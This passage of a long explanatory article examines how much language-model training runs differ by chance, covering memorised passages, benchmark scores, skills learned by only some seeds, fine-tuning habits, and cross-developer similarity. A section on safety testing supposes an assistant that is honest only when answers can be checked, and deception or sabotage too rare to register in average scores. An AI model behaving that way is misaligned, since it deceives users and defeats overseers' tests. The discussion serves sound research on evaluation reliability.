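| 11 | 24,300 | 0% | 0% |

With the higher loss, each run knows about 1,090 facts. If runs learn facts independently, two of them disagree about half of the facts in a 50% row and about 18% of those in a 10% or 90% row. That comes to 990 facts that only one of the two knows. With the lower loss, each run knows about 3,370 facts and the two disagree about 2,970. Both runs now know nearly all the facts with 300 mentions, but most of their disagreements are now about rarer facts, and there are more of those. If every row had the same number of facts, the number of disagreements would stay the same.

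This explanation depends on some source of luck, and the order of the data is an obvious candidate. If a fact has ten mentions scattered at random through training, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them falls in the last tenth, which leaves the model at least a tenth of training in which to forget it. For a fact with 100 mentions, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model knew at intervals of 20,000 steps and found that it kept learning some and forgetting others throughout training. The largest share of newly learned facts came in the last interval. Two models trained on the same rare facts in a different order could easily end up knowing different ones.

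The width of the band depends on how much luck matters compared with features of the fact. Some rare facts appear in clear, varied sentences or are easy to guess from related facts, and these advantages are the same for every run. If they matter much more than luck, each fact will have nearly the same threshold in every run, and two runs will learn mostly the same rare facts. The estimated correlation of 0.5 between the learning times of equally rare tokens suggests that both matter, but it comes from small models and from tokens of all kinds.

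The biography experiments would be a good way to test directly whether chance or features of the facts decide which facts a model learns. The biographies are equally common and have the same format, so frequency can't explain why a model knows one and not another. Suppose a researcher trained two models with different random seeds, at a setting where each learns half of the facts. If chance alone decided which half, the models would have about 25% of all the facts in common, and if features of the facts decided, they would have close to 50% in common. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for facts, though researchers have compared which passages different runs memorise word for word.

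## How much memorised text two runs share

Recited passages are easier than facts to compare between runs, because a computer can check them word for word. Ken Liu, Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, while studying whether a model that completes a passage exactly must have been trained on it.

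They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 25 tokens exactly. This identified 151,598 memorised passages. They removed these passages from the data, trained new models from scratch on the rest, and counted how many of the removed passages each new model could still complete.

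The weakest filter removed only exact copies of the 50-token passages, about 0.05% of the data. A stronger filter also removed any 50-token stretch that shared 20 consecutive tokens with a memorised passage, and the strongest lowered that threshold to 10. To see how much the results depended on chance, Ken Liu and colleagues trained five models on each filtered dataset, varying only the randomness of training, such as the shuffling of the data.

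| Filter | Completed per run, mean (standard deviation) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Shared by runs 1 and 2 | Expected by chance | Shared by all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies | 62,271 (2,191) | 60,742 | 63,297 | 49,606 | 25,400 | 34,185 |
| 20 tokens | 12,029 (426) | 12,066 | 12,007 | 8,916 | 960 | 5,897 |
| 10 tokens | 4,073 (80) | 3,923 | 4,085 | 3,330 | 110 | 2,666 |

The chance column shows the overlap expected if the two runs were unrelated. With exact filtering, run 1 completed 40.1% of the 151,598 passages and run 2 completed 41.8%, so unrelated runs would share 0.401 × 0.418 × 151,598, or about 25,400. The actual overlap was nearly twice that, or 82% of the passages that run 1 completed. With the 20-token filter, the overlap was 74% of run 1's passages, more than nine times the chance level. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.66 with the weakest filter, 0.72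 with the middle one and 0.83 with the strongest.

Ken Liu and colleagues describe the overlap as not very high, which is fair in the sense that one run's list of memorised text doesn't show exactly what the next run will memorise. But the overlap is far above chance.

### Steady totals, changing passages

With the 20-token filter, the totals for runs 1 and 2 differ by only 59 passages, but run 1 completed 3,150 passages that run 2 did not, and run 2 completed 3,091 that run 1 did not. These differences almost cancel in the totals, much as better and worse predictions on individual tokens cancel in the loss.

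A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose every run completes the same 5,800 passages, each run has an even chance of completing each of another 12,500, and no run completes the rest. Those sizes are chosen to fit the first two rows below, so only the other three test the model:

| Number of runs | Shared passages in the simple model | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12,050 | 12,066 |
| 2 | 8,925 | 8,916 |
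| 3 | 7,360 | 7,478 |
| 4 | 6,580 | 6,523 |
| 5 | 6,190 | 5,897 |

The model fits well except at the fifth run, where the mismatch suggests that some of the 5,800 "certain" passages are only very likely to be memorised. The threshold account predicts a similar band of uncertain facts. The real probabilities probably range smoothly from 0 to 1, and the model fits the exact filter's results less well, predicting that five runs would share about 38,700 passages when they shared 34,185.

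The size of the set of passages shared by all runs is uncertain. Ken Liu and colleagues see the set converging as they add runs, but with exact filtering, adding the fifth run still removed 3,469 passages, or 9% of the set. More runs would presumably shrink it further.

The totals vary little between runs, but more than they would if chance affected each passage separately. With exact filtering, 24,827 passages were completed by only one of the first two runs. If each passage had its own fixed chance of being completed, independent of the others, that much turnover would give the totals a standard deviation of about 110 (the square root of half of 24,827). The measured standard deviation was 2,191, so runs must complete or miss large groups of passages together. One likely reason is that thousands of passages come from the same template, and a run that learns the template well can complete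 them all. The experiment may therefore contain far fewer than 151,598 independent tests, even though it uses that many passages.

As with facts, some of the differences in what runs memorise may come from the order of the data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that in the Pythia models, other training text tends to push the weights in directions that undo the memorisation of duplicated passages, which is why such passages need so many repetitions. How much memorisation is undone after a passage's last copy could differ from run to run.

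### Why so many passages survive in every run

Most of the common core seems to be text that a model can reconstruct from similar text. Ken Liu and colleagues searched the training data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen survivors and found some for each. For example, the models could still complete the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution after the exact passage was removed. The filter removed only exact matches, so it left in documents that quoted the passage with a lower-case "state" or with an ellipsis in place of a few words.

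Many other survivors are templates. Citations of Course Hero study guides have the same form for every book, and pages that host slide presentations print the title twice, so a model only has to copy it. With the 10-token filter, the survivors include lists of the letters of the alphabet and calendars of consecutive days. Any competent model can continue these without memorising them, which probably explains why chance-corrected agreement was highest with this filter. GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, also completed a larger share of the survivors as the filter became stronger.

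Two other studies support the idea that near-copies matter. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined 177 cases in which a model reproduced an email address after further fine-tuning, although the data contained no exact duplicates of the address. When the researchers removed text with overlapping fragments, such as the person's name, and repeated that stage of training, the model still memorised only 10 of the addresses.

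*Apertus* (2025), a technical report on an open multilingual model, describes a similar effect in pretraining. The developers left some tokens of each passage out of the loss to discourage memorisation. But the web contains slightly different versions of many Project Gutenberg books, and a shift of one token changed which tokens the method left out. The model could then learn from one version the tokens left out of another.

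Ken Liu and colleagues also showed this by deliberately fine-tuning models on many damaged copies of a recent text, with about half the tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 500 million parameters learned to complete the original, which it had never seen intact.

### What the overlap leaves out

The experiment does not measure how much ordinary memorisation two runs share. That would require training two models on the same complete dataset and comparing the passages each memorised. Here, only the original model was trained on the full passages, and Ken Liu and colleagues did not repeat that run. They also tested the new models only on passages the original had memorised, so the counts omit anything a new model memorised from the remaining text.

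The most informative passages for this question are those that a model can complete only after seeing an exact copy. With exact filtering, the first two runs both failed to complete the same 77,165 passages, about half of the total. Similar text was not enough to reconstruct these passages, so they may well be more like specific facts than the templates are. But it is unknown whether a second model trained on the full data would memorise the same ones.

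The word-for-word test may also exaggerate the differences between runs, because a model fails if it gets even one of the 25 tokens wrong. In run 1, allowing errors of up to five tokens would raise the share of completed passages from 40% to 54%, so when only one run completed a passage, the other may sometimes have been only a few tokens off.

The overlap could be higher or lower for facts. A birthplace is only a few tokens long, so a model has fewer chances to get it wrong, and it can learn the fact from different sentences in the data. But templates account for much of the agreement here, and a model can't work out a rare birthplace from a template.

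### Counterfactual memorisation

To separate passages like these, researchers need a measure of memorisation that ignores what a model could have learned from other text. Chiyuan Zhang, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define one for a training document x:

counterfactual memorisation of x = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

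The score is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable prediction is correct. Suppose models predict 70% of the tokens in a news report correctly if they trained on it and 45% if they didn't. The report's counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 0.25. For a standard notice about stock options, the figures might be 95% and 92%, a difference of 0.03, even though a model could reproduce almost all of the notice.

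Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three collections of text. They trained each model on a random quarter of about 2 million documents, so the training data of roughly 100 models included any given document and that of the other 300 or so did not. They could therefore use the same 400 models to estimate how much every document was memorised, without retraining for each one.

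The highest scores, around 0.6, went to unusual text such as passages in capitals, recipes laid out as lists, and pages that mix languages. Reports of particular events came next, and templates scored close to zero. Among documents with near-copies in the data, those with more copies tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). More copies mean more memorisation under the usual test, which checks whether a model can recite a passage. The results differ because a model that never saw one copy has probably seen another. Very difficult documents also scored low, because even models trained on them predicted them poorly.

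By this measure, the passages that all five runs completed after exact filtering hardly count as memorised, because the new models could complete them without training on an exact copy. These passages make up 23% of the original list. However, Ken Liu and colleagues trained only one model with the passages, so their experiment gives only half of the comparison for any passage.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues explain that comparing two models whose training data differ by only one document doesn't reveal that document's effect, because the randomness of training hides it. Their rankings of documents were unreliable when they used only a few models, and became stable at somewhere between 96 and 192. Training that many models takes a lot of compute, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure that needs less, while keeping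 the same definition of a document's effect as a reference point.

However, a high score doesn't show that every run memorises the document. A score of 0.25 could mean that each model gains 25 percentage points from seeing it, or that a quarter of the models gain close to 100 points and the rest gain nothing. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, whether a model memorises the document depends on the run. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to look at how scores vary among the models that saw the document. In this study the models also trained on different selections of other documents, so some of that variation would come from the data rather than the seed.

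### Memorisation across model families

Comparisons between model families show which kinds of text they tend to memorise. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families, most with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. They gave each model 32 tokens from its own training data and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly.

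In every family, the share of memorised passages rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The share ranged between families from nearly 10% for the largest StarCoder model, which trained only on code, to as little as a hundredth of that for the first OLMo models. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the training data. OLMo 3 memorised a smaller share than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, even though it is the more capable family.

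Much of what the models memorised was code and other highly structured text, which made up 74% of the memorised text for the largest Pythia model and 40% for the largest OLMo 2 model. These percentages depend on the sample, because Chen and colleagues took the same number of passages from each source regardless of how much of the training data it supplied. Within most families, ordinary prose made up a larger share of what the larger models memorised.

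Apart from StarCoder, the families also had similar frequency thresholds. Memorised passages tended to have more common tokens, and larger models could memorise passages with rarer tokens. But the models memorised some passages with low frequencies and missed others with high frequencies, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of some randomness. Other features of a passage, such as how repetitive it is, may also contribute, and repeated runs would be needed to separate their effect from randomness.

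The study tested each family on its own data, so it shows that models memorise similar kinds of text, but not that they memorise the same passages. For books, there is some evidence that they do. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models from three providers had memorised very similar parts of the same books, and attributes this to overlap in their training data. Famous books have many copies and quotations online, so they are probably far above the threshold for every large model.

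### The missing comparison for facts

No known study compares specific facts across seeds. The closest evidence comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who found a kappa of about 0.5 between Pythia runs on multiple-choice science questions. Those questions test a general sense of plausibility as well as factual knowledge, and a model can choose the right option without being able to produce the answer itself.

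Their results during training show why agreement alone is not evidence of shared knowledge. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to do better than guessing, and fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000. The early agreement probably came from crude preferences that all the runs shared, such as favouring options with common words.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) does test specific facts at successive checkpoints of an OLMo model and again finds that frequency strongly predicts recall. But checkpoints from one run can't show whether another run would have learned the same rare facts.

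Anyone could test the public Pythia runs on a list of factual questions, but models this small may get too few rare facts right for a useful comparison. The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained with different seeds on 210 billion tokens would allow a better test, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the checkpoints were not publicly available.

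## Skills and behaviours that vary between runs

Not knowing a birthplace affects one answer, but lacking a skill such as long addition, or having a habit such as leaving out part of what a user asked for, can affect thousands. Total scores on benchmarks (standard tests of capability) mostly don't differ widely between seeds, as they would if chance often determined which skills a run acquired. The largest differences appear on inputs unlike the training data, and in habits that the training doesn't determine.

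### Benchmark scores across seeds

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the fifty Pythia runs on eight benchmarks. On four of them, including logic puzzles and a harder set of science questions, every model did about as well as guessing. On the other four, the researchers looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only the two 410-million-parameter runs mentioned earlier.

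That rule alone doesn't show that anything went wrong with the two runs, because if scores follow a bell curve, chance would put about five of the 200 outside the band. The loss spikes during their training are better evidence, since no other runs had them. A developer watching the loss would have noticed both runs.

Measures of gender bias varied much more between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this reflects unreliable tests, some of them small or badly made, rather than real differences between the models. The order of events was more consistent. Models learned grammatical gender between steps 100 and 1,000, and suddenly developed a strong preference for male words at about the same time.

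Larger models can vary more on a single benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that a new seed can change accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points while barely affecting perplexity. Scores on some tests vary little because every model fails them. For example, when a text gave three people's birth years and named another person born in the same year as each, these models could only guess the birth years of the other three people.

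Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, report much steadier scores. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds on 21 billion tokens, changing both the starting weights and the data order. Its average over ten benchmarks stayed within half a point, but some individual tests moved much more:

| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range |
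| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over ten benchmarks | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 47.4 | 47.0 | 47.7 | 0.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 73.3 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 1.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 32.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 2.0 |
| BLiMP, all grammar | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 1.6 |
| BLiMP, words such as "ever" | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 8.0 |

(The last row tests whether a model prefers "Nobody has ever left" to "Somebody has ever left". BLiMP is not one of the ten benchmarks in the average.)

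### Averages, small tests and moving checkpoints

The average score is steady partly because gains on some tests offset losses on others. Seed 3 scored 2.0 points higher than seed 1 on OpenBookQA but 1.5 points lower on a test of social situations. If scores on ten tests varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

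Percentage scores also tend to vary less between runs when a test has more questions. In the imaginary birthplace quiz, models A and B tied at 70 out of 100 because the 20 questions that only one of them got right happened to divide evenly. If a coin toss had decided who won each of those questions, the gap between their scores would have had a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points. On a quiz of 10,000 questions with the same rate of disagreement, the standard deviation would be √2,000, or about 45 questions, less than half a percentage point. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions and COPA has 100, so it makes sense that HellaSwag scores were steadier.

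This calculation assumes that the model's answers to different questions are independent. The BLiMP questions about words such as "ever" include thousands of sentence pairs, yet the score still moved by 8 points between runs. A run that handles these words slightly differently will presumably answer many pairs differently, much as a run that learns a template can complete thousands of memorised passages. Adding more questions of the same kind would not make the score vary less between runs.

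Scores also change within a single run. One 3-billion-parameter model from Yamaguchi and colleagues fell from 79.5% on BLiMP after 84 billion tokens to 64.4% after 100 billion, while its average on the ten benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 59.1%. Someone who tested only the last checkpoint might conclude that the training method was bad for grammar.

In twelve settings, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models trained with and without a brief warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary pretraining. In six of the settings, whether the warm-up appeared to help on BLiMP depended on whether they used the last checkpoint or the average of the last six. This choice never changed the conclusion for the ten-benchmark average.

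Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters and found that swings in task scores during training did not consistently shrink as model size increased. During the last fifth of the largest model's training, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for its overall score but 2.9 for its multiple-choice score. Answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints made the scores somewhat steadier and slightly higher.

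Some of the gap between two seeds at their final checkpoints therefore depends on when training stopped. Yamaguchi and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging six checkpoints for every figure in the table. They also had only three seeds, and the gap between the best and worst of eight runs is typically about 1.7 times the gap among three, even when the underlying variation is the same. So a swing of 2 to 4 points on single benchmarks may be largely consistent with a range of half a point in a smoothed average. The single-benchmark swing may matter more to users, however, because a developer usually releases one checkpoint and users ask it particular kinds of question.

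### Skills that only some runs learn

Two models can also score nearly the same on familiar inputs and very differently on unfamiliar ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the fine-tuning examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier added on top. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

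The researchers then tested sentences in which the subject and object change places. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies mainly on shared words will classify it as if it does. Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0% to 66% across copies. Scores on the ordinary test were almost no help in predicting this, since two copies could be a point apart there and far apart on the swapped sentences.

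In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how such differences change with model size. They trained small transformers, using 200 seeds at each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task learnable, they had the models write the answer backwards and gave them markers showing which digits belonged together.

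At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. Single-layer models always failed on the longer sums, even though they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. A highly successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers, and the share of runs in it grew gradually as models got larger.

This affects how researchers interpret sudden jumps in capability as models grow. Most studies train only one model of each size. The invented numbers below show how a steady improvement in the odds can look very different depending on luck. A run that fails scores 5% at every size:

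| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Score if it succeeds | Average score | Success at every size | Success from size 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 9.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 21.5% | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 37.5% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 80% | 57.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher with the runs in the last column would see a dramatic jump between sizes 2 and 3, although nothing special happens there, while a researcher with the runs in the second-to-last column would see a smooth rise. With one run per size, a researcher has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump somewhere, a 41% chance of seeing the score rise and fall, and about a 1% chance of seeing success at every size.

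Zhao and colleagues plotted real examples of both a jump and a smooth rise, using a counting task with 250 seeds. They chose the two most extreme seeds, so the plots show what is possible rather than typical. A seed number that does well or badly at one model size is no more likely to do so at another, because the starting weights of a larger model bear no meaningful relation to those of a smaller one.

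Some researchers argue that jumps like these come from strict scoring. A 40-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If accuracy on each digit rises from 90% to 99%, and errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 1.5% to 67%. To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, a measure that changes smoothly as a model improves. The runs still formed two clusters on this measure, so strict scoring can't be the whole explanation.

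### The same split in language

Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters when models learned to turn statements into questions. English speakers turn "The bird that can sing will fly" into "Will the bird that can sing fly?" by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, which would produce "Can the bird that sing will fly?". The question examples in the training data fit both rules, so a model could predict them equally well with either.

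The researchers trained 80 models per setting and tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. Most six-layer models got everything right, but some got everything wrong because they had consistently learned the other rule. Three-layer models didn't split like this and scored around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule fully. In this experiment, extra capacity made the runs differ more. Some models learned the wrong rule even when all the statements in the training data were of the kind that encourages the right one.

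A third experiment used existing Qwen models and the MMLU exam. Training many language models from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers made 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter model, gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required multiple-choice format. At 10%, some copies learned the format and scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing, while others still scored close to zero. Above 20%, all the copies learned the format.

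With 10% exam questions, all copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model also learned the format. Across the 80 seeds, the language-modelling losses formed a single smooth cluster, but the exam results did not. A developer could therefore have told little from the loss about which kind of run they had.

The exam and addition results resemble the threshold account of facts, in that chance matters most near a certain model size or amount of relevant data. A larger model might likewise learn one skill reliably, but harder skills in only some runs. The question-forming models differ because both rules were easy enough to learn and the training examples did not determine which one a model would learn.

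Ordinary language models probably vary less than the models in these experiments. The addition models were trained on one narrow task, and the Qwen copies had to relearn a damaged skill from little data. A large model is trained on trillions of tokens, which contain many kinds of evidence for the same rule. Still, *Physics of Language Models* leaves length generalisation out of its comparisons between architectures because it is too sensitive to seeds and training order.

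### Habits that appear after fine-tuning

Post-training can introduce variation even when every run starts from the same pretrained model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with about 35 billion parameters to write out its reasoning in Greek. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. After weeks of trying to explain differences between training recipes, they repeated one recipe with only the seed changed:

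| Seed | Answer line missing | Greek share of the reasoning | Logic score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 10% | 1.00 | 56.2 | 76.2 |
| 43 | 41% | 1.00 | 35.6 | 68.7 |
| 44 | 3% | 1.00 | 54.0 | 76.4 |

Every question came with an instruction to end the answer with a line in a particular form. The model from one run left this line out 3% of the time, and the model from another left it out 41% of the time. The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling didn't cause the difference.

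The average score moved by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. They estimate that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40. These estimates are rough because they rely on a standard deviation of 4.4 points calculated from three runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

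A lower score didn't always mean a weaker model. Each logic question asked whether a statement was true, false or impossible to determine. In one case, changing the seed reduced accuracy on the true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting accuracy on the other two kinds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a new preference for answering "unknown" rather than a loss of reasoning ability.

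The language of the reasoning didn't vary, plausibly because the reasoning examples demonstrated it so often that little was left to chance. But the figure was already at its maximum, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed. The length of the reasoning is more informative. Its median fell from about 1,000 words before fine-tuning to between 132 and 152 words in the three runs, a nearly identical reduction in each.

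Further training can also correct an unreliable habit. In a related version of the model, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and cut the share of missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5%. A control with random rewards showed no such improvement. Developers can correct a habit this way only if they have noticed it, and someone who had trained only seed 44 would have had little reason to check for missing answer lines.

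### Reinforcement learning and personality

Reinforcement learning may amplify chance differences between runs, because the model usually trains on answers it has generated itself. An early change in its behaviour therefore also changes its later training data. In pretraining, by contrast, the model's predictions don't affect the data it trains on.

A simple urn example shows how this can happen. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws, the share of red balls settles near a fixed value, but that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If red stands for a playful answer and blue for a formal one, and users reward both equally, two runs of the same procedure could end up with quite different styles.

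Real reinforcement learning is less extreme than the urn. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and their rewards may favour one style. The urn suggests that chance should matter most for traits that don't affect the reward. A model's tone is more likely to be such a trait than its ability to solve equations.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" has said that a developer can keep the dataset unchanged, use a new seed for reinforcement learning and get a slightly different personality. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's personality can't be recreated* reports the statement and credits a video posted on X. According to roon, recreating a personality is very hard even within one training run, and OpenAI tries to limit drift in personality because users become attached to particular models.

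Roon was in a position to know this, but gave no measurements of how large the differences are or how many runs they appeared in. Roon also wasn't neutral in the dispute over GPT-4o, because Roon had publicly wished for the model's end while some users wanted it back. The claim is about training a new model with the same personality, and a developer that has kept the old weights can run the old model again.

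### Safety tests and path dependence

AI safety researchers call training path-dependent when chance details, such as the order of the data, affect how the finished model behaves. This matters whenever someone tests one model to learn about another. A developer might find no sign of deception in an assistant, then retrain it with the same recipe after fixing an unrelated fault. If training is strongly path-dependent, the earlier result may not apply to the new model. Testing the exact weights that a developer releases avoids this problem, though it can still miss behaviour that appears only on untested inputs.

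One reason to rely on earlier tests is that pretraining is stable. Loss and average scores change little between seeds, and the runs above a billion parameters that Suzuki and colleagues compared became harder to tell apart as training continued. Fine-tuning examples can also produce a behaviour consistently, as they did with Greek reasoning. A developer that trains hard for some safety property might therefore expect to get it every time, at least on inputs similar to those in training. If a run goes badly wrong, there may be an obvious sign, such as the loss spikes in the two unusual Pythia runs.

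Sceptics can reply that safety depends heavily on unusual inputs, where runs differ most. The 100 BERT copies, for example, looked interchangeable on the ordinary test. Deception or sabotage might also be too rare to visibly affect an average score. The three Greek runs started from identical pretrained weights and still behaved differently, so assistants can vary between runs even when pretraining is stable.

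The two sides differ most over cases where more than one rule fits the training. For example, developers might reward an assistant for honesty only on questions whose answers they can check. "Be honest" and "be honest when someone can check" would then earn the same rewards. As in the question-forming experiment, one run might learn the first rule and another the second. Tests made of checkable questions couldn't distinguish the two runs.

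However, when two rules fit the training data equally well, a model may still be more likely to learn one than the other. In the question-forming experiment, changing the mixture of statements changed how many runs learned each rule. A large pretrained model may already be so strongly biased towards one kind of honesty that every seed produces it. No published experiment with repeated runs of a frontier assistant settles whether this happens, and small models trained on artificial grammar provide only weak evidence.

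Without a reason to expect consistency between runs, one good result proves very little about a training recipe. If 95% of the recipe's runs had a flaw, a single run would still have a 5% chance of being clean, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ten clean runs rule out rates above 26%, and it takes 59 to rule out rates above 5%. These figures assume that the test always detects the flaw. Pretraining 59 copies of a frontier model is not feasible, although repeating only the post-training would cost less.

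Weak path dependence could be a problem if every run developed the same flaw, because a new seed wouldn't help and the developer would have to change the data or the training method. With strong path dependence, a developer could train several assistants and keep the safest, but only if its tests measured the right behaviour. For example, picking the BERT copy with the highest ordinary accuracy would have been a poor way to find one that understood who visited whom.

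## Whether models from different developers converge

Two training runs of the same recipe differ only by chance. Models from different developers also differ in their training data, architecture and post-training, so any similarity must come from something the developers share, such as public web pages, or from the test used to compare the models. If Betker is right that a model is essentially its dataset, models from different developers should be alike to the extent that their datasets overlap.

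Researchers can rarely compare models from different developers at equal loss. Companies seldom publish losses for their commercial models, and differences in tokenizer, test text and post-training would make the figures hard to compare. Researchers therefore match models on capability, usually measured by accuracy on a benchmark. This is a rough substitute, because models with the same loss can have different strengths if they were trained on different data.

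### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

The chance correction in the birthplace quiz adjusts for how often accurate models agree because both are right, but it counts any two wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of each model's probabilities.

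For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to an option and adds up the results over all the options. This is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. With a₁ and a₂ for the average probability each model gives to the correct option, and m for the number of options, the agreement expected by chance is:

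expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The second term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the m − 1 wrong options. CAPA then corrects the observed agreement for chance in the same way as kappa.

Suppose the birthplace quiz has four options per question, and models A and B each put all their probability on one option. Each gets 70 of the 100 questions right. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 20. If they pick the same wrong option on 10 of those 20, the observed agreement is 0.70. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38.

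A positive CAPA doesn't prove that two models have learned the same errors, because some questions are harder for all models. Suppose two models each get 95% of the easy half of a quiz right and 45% of the hard half, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Each model's overall accuracy is 70%, and their CAPA is 0.17.

CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. If two identical models assign a probability of 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of three wrong options on every question, their CAPA is 0, but if they are certain of every answer, it is 1. Models could therefore appear to converge just by becoming more confident.

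### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam) and Big-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult tasks). They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's similarity to models from other developers in the same group. They excluded models from the same developer so that they wouldn't mistake the resemblance between a model and its successor for a general trend.

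Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks. It also rose when Goel and colleagues ignored the probabilities and used only each model's chosen option, so growing confidence can't be the whole explanation. Question difficulty is harder to rule out. They found nearly the same similarity on easy and hard questions, with a slight increase on the hardest, but they averaged over weak and strong models, so this doesn't show whether similarity still rises with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty.

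An alternative measure, Jensen–Shannon distance, showed no clear trend. It compares two models' probabilities directly, without adjusting for accuracy, so more accurate models should be closer simply because they share more right answers. The lack of a trend is surprising, but a possible reason is that weak models often spread their probability evenly, which keeps them close together, while confident models are far apart whenever they disagree.

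The values can also be low even where the trend is clear. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon models, one a transformer and one with the Mamba architecture, with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar size and accuracy:

| Pair | CAPA, pretrained models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
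| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

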